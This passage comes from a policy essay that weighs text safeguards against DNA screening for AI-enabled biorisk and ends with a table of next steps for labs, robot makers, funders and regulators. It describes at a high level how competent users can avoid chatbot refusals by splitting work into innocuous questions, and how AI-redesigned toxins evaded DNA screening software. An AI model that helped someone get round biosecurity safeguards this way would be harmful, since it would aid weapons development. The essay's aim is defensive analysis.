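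The case for text safeguards also has a weakness. In Denmark's 2026 biological threat assessment, which Sørensen's essay discusses, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness found that AI gives limited help to people without professional training and significant help to competent ones, especially in developing new weapons. Chatbots make mistakes that only someone who already knows the subject would catch.

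Sørensen argues from this that jailbreaks are not the main danger. A trained scientist can ask a hundred ordinary questions about proteins and purification without mentioning a weapon, so there is no refusal to get past. Many specialised tools never refuse requests. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most AI tools for biological design are open-source and lack guardrails.

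The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports the first half of the argument. The cult had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. Sørensen cites a count of at least six biological attacks that it attempted between 1990 and 1995. All of them failed, and a lack of information was not the main reason.

Anthropic's five cases are mixed evidence. Its classifier did little to impede the two toxin projects, as Sørensen would predict. But it blocked the open request to enhance the chikungunya virus, so competent people sometimes make requests that a safeguard can recognise. Harvard's Belfer Center also disagrees about the near term. It thinks the most immediate risk is that AI lowers barriers for inexperienced people, partly by replacing practical knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. The laboratory trials have not yet shown an effect that large.

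If Sørensen is right, the funder's calculation changes. Suppose only a tenth of the 600 added deaths depend on a jailbreak. Preventing 0.5 percent of those 60 deaths would save 0.3 lives a year, the same as the first robot grant. But the money need not go to robots, because DNA screening also works against people who never needed a jailbreak or never used AI. The same rough calculation gave about 2,600 expected deaths a year from all engineered epidemics, and preventing 0.5 percent of those would save 13 lives a year.

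Screening could be improved. The Danish centre notes that it is voluntary and has let suspicious orders through. In 2025 a Microsoft team showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed them. The team gave the screening companies time to prepare fixes before it published its findings.

### Who should do what next

The ranking of the two risks matters most to a funder, who can move money freely between them. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI shortens work that once required years of expertise and costly laboratories, and that biological design tools can produce molecules never found in nature. DNA screening and disease surveillance would help against such threats even if nobody had used a jailbreak. A funder could also pay for a new laboratory trial with current models to reduce the uncertainty, since the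 results could change the estimate of 600 deaths by more than any safeguard would.

A robot maker cannot prevent an epidemic by spending less on the safety of its own machines, so it should compare robot defences only with one another.

Regulators spend little, but their rules burden others. The Belfer Center warns that rules that go too far could slow medical research, while weak ones could permit a catastrophe. It proposes licensed auditors to check models' safeguards. TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026), from the German parliament's technology assessment office, recommends continuous monitoring of the field. It also discusses precautions such as mandatory checks on DNA orders and risk-based limits on access to powerful biological models. For robots, *ARC* points out that a good benchmark score does not establish what a particular machine can safely do at a particular site.

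| Who decides | What they control | Next effort on weapons information | Next effort on robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | The model's answers, its users' accounts and access to its robot functions | Look for dangerous patterns across whole projects, and give verified biologists a way past mistaken blocks | Train and test refusals while the model is controlling a machine, and check the scene as well as the words |
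| Robot maker | Speed, force, remote access and updates | Very little, unless it sells laboratory robots, in which case it should verify customers | Fix remote flaws first, then add force limits and an independent stop, then a plan checker |
| Funder | Which neglected work gets done | DNA screening, disease surveillance and a new laboratory trial | A few grants for independent guardrail tests on hardware and for fleet security |
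| Regulator | Minimum standards for everyone | Mandatory DNA screening and outside audits of model safeguards | Certification for each type of site, required security updates, and injury reports that include the robot's instructions |
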